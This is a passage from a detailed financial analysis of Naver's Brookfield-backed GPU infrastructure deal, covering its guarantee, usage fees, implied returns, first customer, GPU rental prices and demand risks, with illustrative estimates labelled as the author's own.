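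Even without consolidation, the contract might have put a liability on Naver's balance sheet, because a long contract to use particular equipment can count as a lease. Samil PwC's *배터리 에너지 저장 시스템(BESS) 계약의 회계 이슈* (2026) discusses similar questions for companies that secure battery storage without owning the batteries. A lease liability includes fixed payments but not payments that truly depend on sales, so a revenue-linked fee could have kept much of the cost off Naver's balance sheet. Consolidation makes this irrelevant to the group's accounts.

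### Compared with buying the GPUs

Naver could have borrowed the money and bought the equipment itself. If it borrowed $900 million for the imaginary tranche at 5% interest and repaid it in six equal yearly payments, each payment would be about $177 million and the total about $1.06 billion. That is $350 million less than the estimated usage fees, or $3.5 billion less for the whole deal.

The estimated fees are equivalent to repaying a loan at about 15% annual interest, if Naver Cloud pays once a year and the GPUs are worthless at the end. The effective rate is lower if the fees also cover buildings or other services. A 15% rate would be expensive for a company with Naver's credit rating of AA+, the second-highest from Korea Ratings.

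Naver gets several benefits for the extra cost, including not having to borrow 11.9 trillion won itself. In November 2025 its finance chief, Kim Hee-cheol, expected total capital spending of about 1 trillion won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver to Strengthen AI Infrastructure Investment* (2025). Kim added that new businesses would require another 1 trillion won for GPUs alone. The Brookfield deal is worth about twelve times either figure.

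Brookfield may also take some of the loss if customers pay less than expected. With a bank loan, Naver would owe the same amount however the business did. The value of this protection depends on the unpublished fee formula. If the formula sets a high minimum fee, Naver is paying far more than a borrower would and keeping most of the risk.

### Compared with Meta's deal with Blue Owl

In October 2025, Meta and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital set up a company to build and own Hyperion, a data centre in Louisiana expected to cost about $27 billion. The Blue Owl funds raised much of their contribution by selling bonds. Meta leases the site from the joint company.

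| | Naver and Brookfield | Meta and Blue Owl |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the vehicle | Brookfield's side, 100% | Blue Owl funds, 80%, and Meta, 20% |
| What the vehicle owns | GPUs and data-centre infrastructure | Buildings, power, cooling and network infrastructure |
| Who needs the computing power | Naver Cloud's customers | Meta |
| Length of commitment | Six years for each tranche | Four years at first, with options to extend |
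| Protection for investors | Naver guarantees the payments | Meta guarantees part of the site's value for 16 years |
| Does the user consolidate it? | Yes | No |

In both Naver's deal and Meta's, an outside investor owns the infrastructure, and the technology company promises to limit the investor's losses. Meta can leave after four years but may then have to pay if the site is worth less than an agreed amount. Naver instead backs the fees.

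The biggest difference is what the investors own. A data-centre building can earn rent for decades, so its owner can recover the cost slowly and find another tenant if the first one leaves. GPUs lose their value within years, so Asset Co has to recover most of its money from Naver Cloud in that time. This helps explain why Brookfield wanted a six-year payment obligation, which lasts longer than the first customer's contract.

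Meta is also the final user of its data centre, whereas Naver Cloud has to resell what it buys. Meta can fill idle space with its own work. Naver trains its own models and runs AI services, so it could do the same with some of Asset Co's GPUs, but it is unlikely to need anything close to 200 MW.

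## What has Naver guaranteed, and how much could it lose?

Naver has promised to pay what Naver Cloud owes for the equipment if Naver Cloud does not. The main terms, as 전 and 김 reported them, are:

- **Stated amount:** 18.74 trillion won, which is 64.73% of Naver's equity.
- **Duration:** up to eight years, ending at the end of 2034.
- **Payments:** Naver Cloud must pay for each tranche for six years, counted from the day its duty to pay for that tranche begins.
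- **Damages and penalties:** Naver also guarantees any damages or contractual penalties that Naver Cloud comes to owe under the agreements.
- **Guarantee fee:** Naver Cloud pays Naver 0.4375% a year, which Naver expects to total about 670.7 billion won.

Naver could owe more than 18.74 trillion won, because that figure excludes damages and penalties. Naver did not know whether Naver Cloud would ever owe any, and found the amount too hard to estimate. Contracts like this often include charges for cancelling an order or failing to run equipment properly, but the penalties in this one are not public.

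### Why the guarantee is larger than the investment

Asset Co will spend at most $9 billion, or about 11.9 trillion won. The guarantee covers the usage fees, which must cover that spending and a return for Brookfield and any lenders. Similarly, someone who guarantees six years of a tenant's rent promises the total rent, regardless of what the flat cost to build.

The 18.74 trillion won is the sum of the fees Naver expects to pay if Asset Co spends the full $9 billion. The technology news site ZDNet Korea described it as a nominal total of expected payments, not a fixed obligation. "Nominal" means a won due in 2034 counts as much as one due in 2027.

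The guarantee's end date fits Naver's construction plan. Naver aims to reach 200 MW at the end of 2028, and the last payment on a tranche that starts then would fall at the end of 2034. If a tranche started a year late, its sixth year would fall after the guarantee ends. Naver would then have to extend the guarantee, or Brookfield would have to accept a year without it.

Naver will probably never have the whole 18.74 trillion won outstanding at once, because Naver Cloud will have paid some fees before the last tranche begins. The table below shows the estimated amount remaining at the end of each year. It assumes that 55 MW starts in mid-2027, another 45 MW at the end of 2027 and the last 100 MW at the end of 2028, and that the fee per megawatt is the same throughout.

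| End of year | Fees still to pay | Share of Naver's present equity |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8.9 trillion won | 31% |
| 2028 | 16.7 trillion won | 58% |
| 2029 | 13.6 trillion won | 47% |
| 2030 | 10.5 trillion won | 36% |
| 2031 | 7.4 trillion won | 25% |
| 2032 | 4.3 trillion won | 15% |
| 2033 | 1.6 trillion won | 5% |
| 2034 | Nothing | 0% |

The exchange rate could change these figures. Brookfield's limit is in dollars, and the usage fees may be too. If they are, a return to July's weaker won would raise the expected fees to 20.9 trillion won, or 72% of Naver's equity. While Naver Cloud has customers who pay in dollars, income from them would offset this increase.

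### The guarantee fee

The rate and the total show how Naver calculated the fee:

- 0.4375% of 18.74 trillion won = 82 billion won a year
- 670.7 billion won ÷ 82 billion won = 8.2 years

The period from 27 October 2026 to the end of 2034 is also 8.2 years. Naver therefore seems to have applied the rate to the full amount, as if all the fees were outstanding for the entire period.

The actual charge may be lower. If Naver Cloud paid 0.4375% only on the fees still outstanding, the total would be about 250 billion won under the schedule in the table. Reports of the filing do not make clear which method the two companies will use.

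The guarantee fee lowers Naver Cloud's profit and raises its parent's by the same amount, so it gives the group no extra protection against losses. Parent companies commonly charge for guarantees because tax authorities can object to free ones.

The rate is also a poor guide to the risk. An outside insurer that charged 0.4375% a year would expect to pay out very rarely. But Naver is charging its own subsidiary, and it strongly influences whether that subsidiary can pay.

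### What return do the fees imply?

The fees for a single tranche were equivalent to a loan at about 15% interest. The same calculation for the whole deal gives a rough measure of Asset Co's return. It is the author's illustration and does not come from the contract. Suppose that Asset Co spends 11.9 trillion won at once, and Naver Cloud pays 18.74 trillion won in six equal payments at the end of each year. Each payment is 3.12 trillion won. The implied return is the interest rate *r* at which the six payments are worth as much today as the money spent:

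11.93 = 3.12/(1 + *r*) + 3.12/(1 + *r*)² + … + 3.12/(1 + *r*)⁶

The answer is about 14.7% a year. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different results:

| Assumption | Implied return per year |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 14.7% |
| Asset Co's spending converted at July's exchange rate, 13.3 trillion won | 10.7% |
| A tenth of the fee pays for services such as maintenance or floor space | 10.9% |
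| A fifth of the fee pays for such services | 7% |
| Asset Co sells the GPUs after six years for a fifth of their cost | 17.6% |
| Naver Cloud pays monthly | 17.5% |
| Asset Co buys the equipment a year before the six years begin | 10.9% |

News reports of the filing do not mention which exchange rate Naver used. October's rate is more likely than July's, since the board approved the guarantee in late October. July's rate would apply if Naver had worked out the fees in won during the summer and not updated them.

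A large bank loan suggests the fees cover more than the cost of financing. On 1 November, EconoTimes' *KB Kookmin Wins Mandate to Lead Record $8 Billion Loan for Naver* (2026) relayed a Korea Herald report that KB Kookmin Bank would lead an $8 billion loan for the Brookfield-backed project. KB Kookmin called it South Korea's first GPU financing but did not name the other lenders or disclose the terms.

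If the entire loan goes towards the $9 billion of equipment, Brookfield's fund needs to provide only about $1 billion. If the banks charged 7% and Brookfield earned 15% on its part, both hypothetical rates, six equal yearly payments would total about 15.4 trillion won. That is 3.3 trillion less than Naver expects Naver Cloud to pay. The difference might pay for buildings, maintenance or insurance, or be extra profit for Brookfield. Naver may also have estimated cautiously.

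### Does the guarantee cost Naver anything?

Naver has said that the guarantee is a way to build trust in the contract and does not involve spending money, but accounts differ in how they qualify that claim. In 박's account, the guarantee does not "in itself" lead to any outlay or cost. Naver told ZDNet Korea that it does not lead to immediate spending. 김's version has neither qualification, so it sounds like a promise that Naver will never have to pay.

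With those qualifications, the statement is correct. Naver paid Asset Co nothing when it signed the guarantee and will pay nothing under it as long as Naver Cloud pays. Critics such as 정, who saw the risk as Naver's, are concerned with what happens if the business does badly. In November, 유 wrote that Naver would need outside customers to make the project profitable in the long term.

The guarantee makes Naver liable for the same bill as Naver Cloud, without changing the amount. If the fee formula produced a bill of zero for an idle year, Naver would owe nothing under the guarantee for that year, apart from any damages or penalties.

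Naver would suffer from Naver Cloud's losses even without a guarantee, because Naver Cloud is its subsidiary. But a parent can normally let a subsidiary fail and lose only what it has invested. The guarantee removes that option by making Naver's support a legal duty. Naver would probably have supported Naver Cloud anyway, because it runs the systems behind Naver's search engine and other services.

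That duty is valuable to Asset Co's lenders because they depend on Asset Co's income, which comes from Naver Cloud. According to EconoTimes, lenders were expected to examine whether Naver Cloud could pay the fees and how much the GPUs would be worth if sold. The guarantee largely addresses the first concern, since Naver is much better able to pay than a new AI business. It doesn't affect the GPUs' resale value, but lenders may not need to sell them if the fees continue.

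Adding the 18.74 trillion won to Asset Co's debts would overstate what the Naver group owes. Asset Co will repay its loan from the guaranteed fees, so the total would count much of the same money twice.

### Is there a minimum fee?

A partial minimum would explain how a fee linked to revenue can also carry a six-year duty and a guarantee. Naver's guarantee filing does not mention a minimum, but it only summarizes the agreements. 전 asked whether the fee would fall to zero if the first customer left and Naver Cloud needed time to replace it, but found no answer in the filing.

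The KB Kookmin loan makes a minimum payment more likely. Banks that lend $8 billion against $9 billion of equipment have little protection if its value falls, and GPUs lose value quickly. The banks would normally want income that continues when the equipment is idle. A pure share of revenue would leave them dependent on customers whose contracts may end before the loan does.

ZDNet Korea reported that the 18.74 trillion won is not a fixed obligation, which is evidence against a completely fixed fee. The fee could still have a minimum, with the total varying with sales above it. A minimum somewhere between zero and the full fee fits the published information best.

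The minimum might also be set up to soften a bad year. For example, Naver Cloud could owe a certain total over six years and make up one year's shortfall with higher payments later. Or Asset Co could keep some cash in reserve to pay its lenders during a gap. Such terms would make a short gap easier to survive but would not help much if customers stayed away.

### Three cases

The cases below apply the three fee formulas to the same imaginary 20 MW tranche. In a year of full use, customers pay $300 million, Asset Co's fee is $236 million and electricity costs $24 million. The second formula has a minimum fee of $150 million. Each amount is what Naver Cloud would have left in total over six years, after paying for electricity and Asset Co's fee but before paying for staff, buildings and the guarantee fee.

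| Case | Share of revenue | Minimum plus share | Fixed fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full use for six years | $240 million | $240 million | $240 million |
| One year without a customer | $200 million | $50 million | Loss of $36 million |
| No customer in any year | Nothing | Loss of $900 million | Loss of $1.42 billion |

**At full use**, customers' payments cover the fee and Naver pays nothing under the guarantee. In this example, Naver Cloud has $40 million a year left, or 13% of revenue, before its other costs. 최 (2026), an analyst at DS Investment & Securities, wrote in June that Naver was aiming for a double-digit profit margin and expected the business to become profitable early.

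If revenue is higher than expected, the most important term is how the fee changes. If Asset Co takes 79% of the extra revenue, most of the benefit goes to Brookfield's side. With a fixed fee, Naver Cloud would keep all the extra revenue. Total fees could exceed 18.74 trillion won if Asset Co receives a large share and customers pay more than Naver assumed.

**A year's gap between customers** could easily happen, because the first customer's contract lasts four or five years and Naver Cloud must pay for six. Under a fixed fee, one idle year would use up all the money left from the other five. Naver Cloud could probably pay for one such year on one tranche from its other income, so Naver might not have to pay under the guarantee, but the group would still lose the money.

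Naver Cloud could reduce the loss by renting out the GPUs for short periods, but it might have to accept a much lower price. 최 noted that recent long-term contracts around the world were priced at several times the spot price, which customers pay for immediate use without a long commitment. If the spot price were a third of the contract price, the imaginary tranche would earn $100 million in the gap year. Naver Cloud would still be $136 million short under the fixed fee, before paying for electricity.

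Whether this year causes a large loss depends mainly on the minimum fee, but also on whether Naver Cloud can carry a shortfall into the next year and whether Naver may use idle GPUs for its own services without paying the full fee. If several tranches start together and their customers have similar contracts, the gaps could come at the same time.

If Naver Cloud cannot find customers before Asset Co orders the equipment, Naver may lose little, because no duty to pay begins until the equipment is ordered. But Naver could still owe money if the contract requires it to use a minimum share of the $9 billion or sets a penalty for using less. The guarantee would cover that penalty, which is not included in the 18.74 trillion won.

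The danger is greater if demand disappears after Asset Co has bought the GPUs. With a fixed fee, Naver Cloud would owe $1.42 billion over six years for the hypothetical tranche. If demand disappeared for the full 200 MW, the fees would be 3.12 trillion won a year while Naver Cloud was paying for every tranche. Naver's operating profit in 2025 was 2.21 trillion won, according to *하반기 마진 압박 불가피하지만, AI DC가 열어줄 상방* (김 and 김, 2026), a report by the brokerage Hanwha. Before depreciation and amortisation, it was 2.95 trillion won.

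Naver could survive one year like that, since it had at least 3.7 trillion won more cash than debt at the end of 2025. Several such years in a row would seriously threaten its finances. In that case, the most important terms would be whether Naver Cloud can end the contract early, how much it must pay to do so, and whether Asset Co has to look for another user and deduct that user's payments from what it is owed.

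Naver would lose the full 18.74 trillion won only if Asset Co bought everything, customers paid nothing for six years and the contract gave no relief. This is very unlikely, partly because Naver can stop ordering when sales are poor. A loss of one or two trillion won is much more plausible. For example, if all 200 MW stood idle for a year, the $150 million minimum in the table would come to about 2 trillion won across the ten tranches.

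### Credit ratings

In July, Korea Ratings had a stable outlook on Naver's AA+ rating. 하 and 송 wrote that the AI factory plan would have a limited immediate effect on Naver's creditworthiness, which rests partly on its low debt and large cash holdings. They expected profits to become less predictable, and thought the pressure could be greatest at the start, when Naver would be paying for capacity that customers weren't yet using.

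The October contract resolved some of their questions, including who would own the equipment and how Naver would account for it. Their concern about payment obligations became more specific, because Naver itself now guarantees those obligations. Their July opinion predates the guarantee, so it is not an assessment of it.

In its June plan, Naver said that it and Nvidia would find customers around the world together and share revenue and business risk. 하 and 송 also noticed that Naver changed this wording in its July filing, and they wanted to see how much risk Nvidia would bear under the final contract.

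No published term of the Brookfield contract requires Nvidia to rent idle GPUs or buy them back. A securities analyst quoted by Edaily still expected Nvidia to act as a backstop if demand or the GPUs' resale value fell. Nvidia has a reason to help, since it owns Naver shares and wants to sell more chips.

The same analyst thought worries about profitability were excessive and described the financing as off-balance-sheet, meaning that the debt would not appear in Naver's accounts. But Naver later announced that it would consolidate Asset Co., which means the debt will appear there.

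Consolidation makes the risk easier for investors to see. FnNews (2026) reported that rating agencies and investors regard long-term lease payments to outside data-centre companies as effectively debt, even when they are not on the balance sheet. KBRA's *AI Credit* (2026) examines the rapid growth of such commitments, including guarantees, at seven large US technology companies. Naver's group accounts should include the bank loan to Asset Co, but they will not include the part of the guaranteed fees that pays Brookfield's future profit.

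### Analysts and the share price

Brokerage analysts welcomed the October contract. An analyst at Daishin Securities said it had reduced uncertainty about the cost and structure of the funding, ZDNet Korea reported. An analyst at Hana Securities said the project was moving from an investment plan to supplying a service. Both also saw Naver's partnerships as a strength, and the Hana analyst pointed to the cash Naver earns from search, advertising and shopping.

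ZDNet Korea contrasted that cash with the position of CoreWeave, a US company that has borrowed heavily to buy the GPUs it rents out. Naver's older businesses make it more likely to survive a bad period. But they also give its guarantee its value, so part of the money they earn is now at risk if the AI factory fails.

The Daishin analyst mentioned another arrangement that could reduce this risk, Nvidia's preliminary agreement with six financial companies, including Brookfield, to raise more than $500 billion for AI cloud businesses. The agreement combines a revenue guarantee for some of the capacity with checks on customers and their ability to pay. Naver has not announced a similar guarantee for its project, but if it received one, someone outside the Naver group would cover part of the loss from idle GPUs.

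Naver's share price rose 15% in the month to 6 August, a period that included the July announcement of the Nvidia and Brookfield plans, according to 김 and 김. The broader South Korean market fell over the same period. At 226,000 won a share, Naver was worth 35.5 trillion won, a little less than twice the amount it later guaranteed. Investors knew about Brookfield's money by then but had not yet seen the guarantee, so the rise is little evidence of how they value the guarantee.

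## Who will buy the computing power, and will they pay enough?

By early December 2026 Naver Cloud had announced one customer for the AI factory, a US company that specialises in inference. Naver did not name the company when it announced the contract on 12 November, and Korean news outlets do not seem to have identified it since.

The contract covers about 20 MW and should bring in about 2 trillion won ($1.5 billion) in total. Naver Cloud will supply a mix of B300 and Vera Rubin chips from 2027. 전 reported that the customer has agreed to use them for four to five years, depending on the chip, so it will pay an average of 400 to 500 billion won a year.

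Many inference companies are start-ups, and that is a large bill for a start-up. The customer is anonymous, so outsiders can't check whether it earns enough to pay. Published accounts of the contract also don't mention whether the customer must pay for computing time it doesn't use, or what it would owe for ending the contract early.

Investors had been waiting for a customer. In October an analyst at Korea Investment & Securities noted that Naver's shares had lost most of their gains since the June announcement of the AI factory. He partly blamed delays in announcing contracts with major tenants, according to Nam (2026), in *Is AI investment slowing Naver's profits?*

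### How much is still unsold

The first contract fills 36% of the 55 MW that Naver plans to open in the first half of 2027, and 10% of the 200 MW planned for 2028. As Sean (2026) pointed out in *What Does Naver Do?*, published on the investment site Second Order, the other 180 MW still need tenants. Naver would need nine more contracts of the same size to fill that capacity.

Naver's chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, told investors on the November earnings call that the company had finished finding customers for its initial 2027 supply, 정 reported. That seems to conflict with the 35 MW of unsold capacity in the first stage alone. She may have meant only the first batch of GPUs, or Naver may intend to use some of the 55 MW itself.

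Naver's finance chief said on the same call that Naver was discussing contracts with more than ten other companies and would announce deals as it signed them. Naver has not published their names, how much computing power they want or how far the talks have progressed. If ten of them each took 20 MW, they would more than fill the factory, but some will probably buy elsewhere or not at all.

Naver Cloud is looking mainly for private corporate customers worldwide. Choi said Naver would seek long contracts with large customers and also sell to fast-growing AI companies, to depend less on any one buyer. For governments and companies abroad that want control over their data, Naver Cloud is preparing a hybrid service, according to 한. Sensitive work would stay in the customer's own data centre, and the rest would run in a private AI factory.

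Brookfield has also promised to help attract customers, but no published term of the October contract obliges it to find anyone.

### "Contracted capacity" is not capacity sold

On the November call Naver also said that its contracted data-centre capacity already exceeded its 2028 target of 200 MW. This does not mean that Naver had sold the whole factory, though it is easy to read it that way, especially because a subheading in ZDNet Korea's report refers to the AI factory's "contract capacity".

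Naver is the buyer in these contracts, which cover space and power it will use, much of it leased. Choi mentioned them while describing how Naver was preparing to supply future customers. The capacity sold is still 20 MW.

The leases reduce the risk that Naver will have customers and nowhere to put their GPUs, but Naver may owe rent before it has any customers, depending on when each lease begins. Roughly 110 MW of the 200 MW would have to be housed outside GAK Sejong, given the site's current power supply. At an assumed rent of 2.5 billion won per MW a year, that space would cost 275 billion won a year. The rent would probably be separate from the fees that Naver has guaranteed.

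### What a megawatt earns and costs

The first contract brings in about 100 billion won per MW over four to five years. Naver expects Naver Cloud to pay Asset Co 18.74 trillion won in usage fees over six years for the full 200 MW, or about 94 billion won per MW. The customer's payments per MW are slightly larger than the fees, but they end one or two years earlier.

The table compares the two on a yearly basis. It is the author's estimate and depends on several assumptions:

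- Every megawatt carries the same fee, although B300 and Vera Rubin equipment probably cost different amounts.
- The fee does not fall when revenue does. This is the worst case for Naver Cloud, because Naver says the fee is linked to revenue.
- Electricity costs 180 won per kilowatt-hour and the equipment runs at full power.
- Space costs 2.5 billion won per MW a year, and staff and maintenance another 0.5 billion. Both figures are invented for illustration.

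| Billion won per MW | Four-year contract | Five-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays each year | 25 | 20 |
| Usage fee each year | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Electricity each year | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Space, staff and maintenance each year | 3 | 3 |
| Left each year of the contract | 4.8 | −0.2 |
| Revenue needed in each remaining year to break even over six years | 10.6 | 21.2 |

With a four-year contract, Naver Cloud makes money for the first four years and then needs customers for two more. It breaks even if it can rent out the used chips in those two years for about 42% of the original price. With a five-year contract, it roughly covers its costs for five years and must then rent out the chips for slightly more than the original price in the sixth, which would be difficult because they would be old. The actual contract mixes the two terms, and Naver has not published how much of the 20 MW is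 on each.

If nobody used the equipment after the first customer left, Naver Cloud would end the six years about 360 to 390 billion won short on the 20 MW.

Naver Cloud needs much less if the usage fee already pays for the building: 12% of the original price in each of the last two years of a four-year contract, or 31% in the last year of a five-year one.

The first contract is worth only about 6 billion won per MW more than six years of fees, so a small price cut could erase the margin. A 10% discount would reduce the customer's payment by 10 billion won per MW. Sean reached a similar conclusion from the structure of the deal, in which Nvidia and the builders are paid first, Brookfield receives a guaranteed fee and Naver Cloud earns its margin last.

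### Why Naver can still expect an operating profit in 2027

Naver expects the AI factory to make an operating profit from 2027, 전 reported. The forecast probably refers to Naver's group accounts, where the usage fee cancels out and depreciation replaces it as a cost. That would explain how Naver can expect a profit even though the contract could barely cover its costs.

Depreciated over six years, the equipment would lose about 9.9 billion won of value per MW a year, compared with a fee of 15.6 billion. Under the table's assumptions, the first contract would then produce an operating profit of 5.5 to 10.5 billion won per MW a year, or 110 to 210 billion won for all 20 MW. Rent on empty buildings could reduce this profit, and most or all of what remained would go to Brookfield's side and the lenders.

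### What GPUs rent for

Rental prices are usually quoted per GPU-hour, meaning one GPU used for one hour. The first contract's price per GPU-hour depends on how many GPUs 20 MW can power. *네이버, 브룩필드·엔비디아서 14조 투자 유치…200㎿ AI 팩토리 구축* (변, 2026) also reported a figure of 100,000 GPUs for 200 MW. At that rate, 20 MW would power about 10,000 GPUs. If each GPU needed 4 kW, the top of the Naver engineers' range, it would power 5,000.

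| GPUs in 20 MW | Price over five years | Price over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $3.40 per GPU-hour | $4.30 per GPU-hour |
| 5,000 | $6.80 per GPU-hour | $8.60 per GPU-hour |

All four prices are below the current market estimate for a B300. On 28 November the chip's implied rental price was $10.85 per GPU-hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The implied price of the older B200 was $9.52.

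A discount for a multiyear commitment would be normal, since it saves the supplier from looking for new customers. In June, however, the DS Investment & Securities analyst 최 noted that recent long-term contracts cost several times the spot price. The gap could have reversed since then, or the two comparisons may use different kinds of prices. An implied price is a market estimate, not the price a particular customer paid.

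Even the same chip rents at widely different prices. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found in July that an H100, an older Nvidia GPU, rented for as little as $1.38 an hour from small clouds and marketplaces. Large cloud companies charged up to $12.29 for on-demand use, which requires no long commitment. Google listed a machine with eight H100s at $88.49 an hour, or about $11 per GPU.

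Part of the price difference covers things other than the chip, such as fast networks, storage, support and the ability to cancel at any time. Big customers also negotiate discounts from list prices. Comparing Naver's price with either end of this range would therefore be misleading.

### Competing with other clouds

Naver Cloud's closest competitors are specialised GPU clouds, often called neoclouds, which rent out large numbers of GPUs and offer fewer other services than a general cloud company. In an interview with 한, Naver Cloud director Kim Byung-jun named CoreWeave as the leading example in the US and Nebius in Europe. He said Asia has no obvious leader yet and Naver Cloud wants to become it. In October, Naver Cloud joined with the Vietnamese technology company FPT to pursue the Asia-Pacific market.

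Kim argued that Naver Cloud can handle everything itself, from designing the data centre to running the cloud service. Its staff aim to give a first response to any fault within five minutes. Choi told investors that Naver could start service soon after the GPUs arrived and so begin earning earlier. Neither gave figures comparing Naver with a competitor. The US contract is better evidence that Naver can win business abroad, where buyers have many other suppliers.

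Cost could be a weakness for Naver Cloud, because the usage fees it pays are much higher than the repayments on a 5% loan for the same equipment. A large cloud company that borrowed at that rate could charge about 24 billion won less per MW, almost a quarter of the first contract's price, and still earn as much. The advantage is smaller if Naver Cloud's fee also covers buildings or services.

Competitors can also run short of chips, power or space. In spring 2026 GPUs were so scarce that SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting a cluster to buying drugs. When supply is that tight, a customer may care more about the delivery date than the price, and the space Naver has secured is valuable. If GPUs become easy to find, customers will have more reason to compare prices.

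### How fast the chips age

Naver Cloud has to sell computing power from its equipment in 2031 to 2033, during the equipment's fifth and sixth years. By then the B300s will be several generations old, and customers will expect to pay less for them.

The H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, gives some idea of what could happen. Four years later, the cheapest suppliers were renting it out for around $1.40 an hour. At that price, chips drawing 2 to 4 kW each would bring in about 4 to 8 billion won per MW a year, less than the 10.6 billion Naver Cloud would need after a four-year contract.

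That is the bottom of the H100 market, though, and demand for the chip has lasted. EconoTimes reported that the H100's price rose in the last week of November. A shortage of new GPUs keeps old ones useful, because customers who can't get the latest chip rent what is available.

Naver Cloud would have little reason to leave old GPUs idle, because electricity costs only about $0.27 to $0.54 per GPU-hour on the same assumptions, and almost any rental price would cover that. Low prices are therefore a more realistic danger than years with no revenue.

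#### Five years or six?

Companies spread the cost of equipment over the number of years they expect to use it. In the second quarter of 2026, Naver raised its estimate for computing equipment from five years to six. Naver said the change reflected how long it expects to use the equipment and would defer about 100 billion won of depreciation a year, according to Nam.

The change raises reported profit at first and lowers it later, but does not save any money. For equipment that cost 300 billion won, yearly depreciation falls from 60 billion won to 50 billion won but continues for an extra year.

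The effect would be larger for Asset Co. Assuming a useful life of five years instead of six would raise its depreciation at full investment from about 2 trillion won a year to 2.4 trillion, and would cut the operating profit estimated above by 2 billion won per MW a year.

Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta have lengthened the assumed lives of their servers in recent years. But in 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of certain servers from six years to five because AI technology was advancing so quickly.

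Amazon's case is relevant because it rents computing to outside customers, who can leave for newer equipment. But Microsoft and Alphabet also rent out computing, so Amazon's decision does not prove that six years is too long. Naver's experience is not a clear guide either, because it has used many of its GPUs for its own services, and a company can keep using an old chip internally long after customers would stop paying a good price for it.

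Naver's depreciation will rise quickly in any case. Kyobo Securities estimated that it would grow from 824 billion won in 2026 to 1.041 trillion in 2028. These figures probably leave out Asset Co's equipment, because they appeared six days before Naver announced the Brookfield contract and said it would consolidate Asset Co. If 100 MW ran throughout 2028, it would add another 1 trillion won of depreciation.

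### Will demand last?

*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 30 November 2026) reported that GPU rental prices rose in 2026 while token prices fell sharply. Both are used to measure demand for AI, and they support opposite conclusions about Naver's prospects.

One argument that demand will last is that people and companies are using far more tokens than before, and every token requires computation. The world could need more GPUs even as each task needs less computing, if AI becomes cheap enough to use for many more tasks. This effect is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist who described it for coal in the 19th century.

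But Naver Cloud's customers have to pay in money, and Phillips found that spending on AI had slowed sharply even as usage surged. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the corporate-spending company Ramp, told Phillips that the heaviest business users of AI were slowing their spending the most. These businesses can now do much of their work with fairly cheap models.

This matters especially for Naver's first customer, an inference company that buys GPU time and sells tokens. It has agreed to pay for GPUs for years, while token prices may keep falling. It can still do well if newer chips and better software let it produce many more tokens per GPU-hour. Cheap open models, one cause of the fall in token prices, may even help, because inference companies often make money by running them for others. But if the company's income falls faster than its costs, it may ask Naver for a lower price or stop paying.

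Brokers interviewed for The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* said that AI start-ups may have rented more servers than they need. When such companies rent out their spare GPUs, they compete with the cloud providers that supplied them, and may accept a low price to recover part of a bill they have to pay anyway.

Larger companies are adding to the supply too. Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reports that Anthropic handed back chips and SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell GPUs from $15.50 to about $11. Parekh also expected US restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to free up GPUs for others. That could affect Naver, because data centre operators there would be looking for new customers in the region where Naver Cloud wants to lead.

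These signs are early and mixed. In the last week of November, the B300's implied price dropped 5.7%, but the B200's rose 4.7%. SpaceX's reduced rent is close to the B300 market estimate and well above what Naver's first customer seems to be paying. Even if prices fell moderately from late-November levels, the first contract would still look cheap.

The cost of a glut to Naver would depend on its timing. If prices fell in 2027, before Asset Co had ordered most of the GPUs, Naver could build a smaller factory and lose mainly the rent on unused space. A fall in 2031 or 2032 would cost more, because the first contracts would be ending while Naver Cloud still had fees to pay.

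## What do Naver, Nvidia and Brookfield each gain?

The deal lets Naver sell computing power without raising $9 billion itself. Nvidia sells the chips and now owns 4.13% of Naver. Brookfield gets fees that Naver has guaranteed.

### Why Naver wants to sell computing power

Naver has used its GPUs mainly for its own search, shopping and AI services. It has to pay for the GPUs whether or not they bring in more advertising or sales.

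Naver's costs are now growing faster than its sales. 정 (2026) reported in *네이버, 3분기 매출 3조4724억원⋯AI·콘텐츠 투자에 영업익 4513억원* that sales in the third quarter of 2026 rose 10.7% from a year earlier, while operating profit fell 20.9%. The 2025 figures below are calculated from those percentages.

| Trillion won | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 3.14 | 3.47 |
| Operating costs | 2.57 | 3.02 |
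| Operating profit | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Profit as a share of sales | 18% | 13% |

AI was only part of the reason. Marketing costs rose 32.3% because Naver ran more promotions and supplied more payment terminals to shops. Infrastructure costs rose 29.1% because Naver received new computing equipment for internal use and opened more data-centre space. 정's headline also mentions investment in content.

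Infrastructure costs would probably have risen even more without Naver's switch to six-year depreciation, which defers about 25 billion won a quarter.

Naver earns something from its own use of AI. It credited AI with helping to increase advertising revenue, and sales in the division that includes advertising and shopping grew 7.3%. But this return is indirect and hard to separate from other influences on advertising, whereas customers who rent GPUs pay for them directly.

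The AI factory could also increase Naver's sales by about a third. At the first contract's price, a full 200 MW would bring in 4 to 5 trillion won a year. Financial News' *NVIDIA Bets 1.48 Trillion Won on Naver, Takes 4.5% Stake* (2026) described this as shifting the focus of Naver's AI business from services to infrastructure.

Profit would grow much less than sales, since most of what customers pay would go to usage fees. The factory also does not reduce what Naver spends on GPUs for itself. Naver expects revenue from the new business from the first half of 2027, so its profits could remain under pressure until then.

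### What Naver brings to the business

Naver's main argument is its experience. It operates about 100,000 GPUs, the most in South Korea, and has GPU space at about 20 locations, according to *Naver Makes a $10 Billion Bet on AI Infrastructure* (Lee, 2026). Lee called the 100,000 GPUs a single cluster, but a Naver Cloud director later said the company's largest cluster had about 4,000. The 100,000 is probably the total across all the locations.

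Running 100,000 GPUs in many separate groups is useful experience with repairs, power and cooling, but it does not prove that Naver can make tens of thousands work on one job, which matters to customers who want to train large models. Inference is easier to divide between groups, so Naver's experience is more relevant to its first customer.

Naver is also standardising its servers so that it can start a service less than a month after getting the equipment. The first customer will pay an average of 33 to 42 billion won a month, so even short delays would be expensive.

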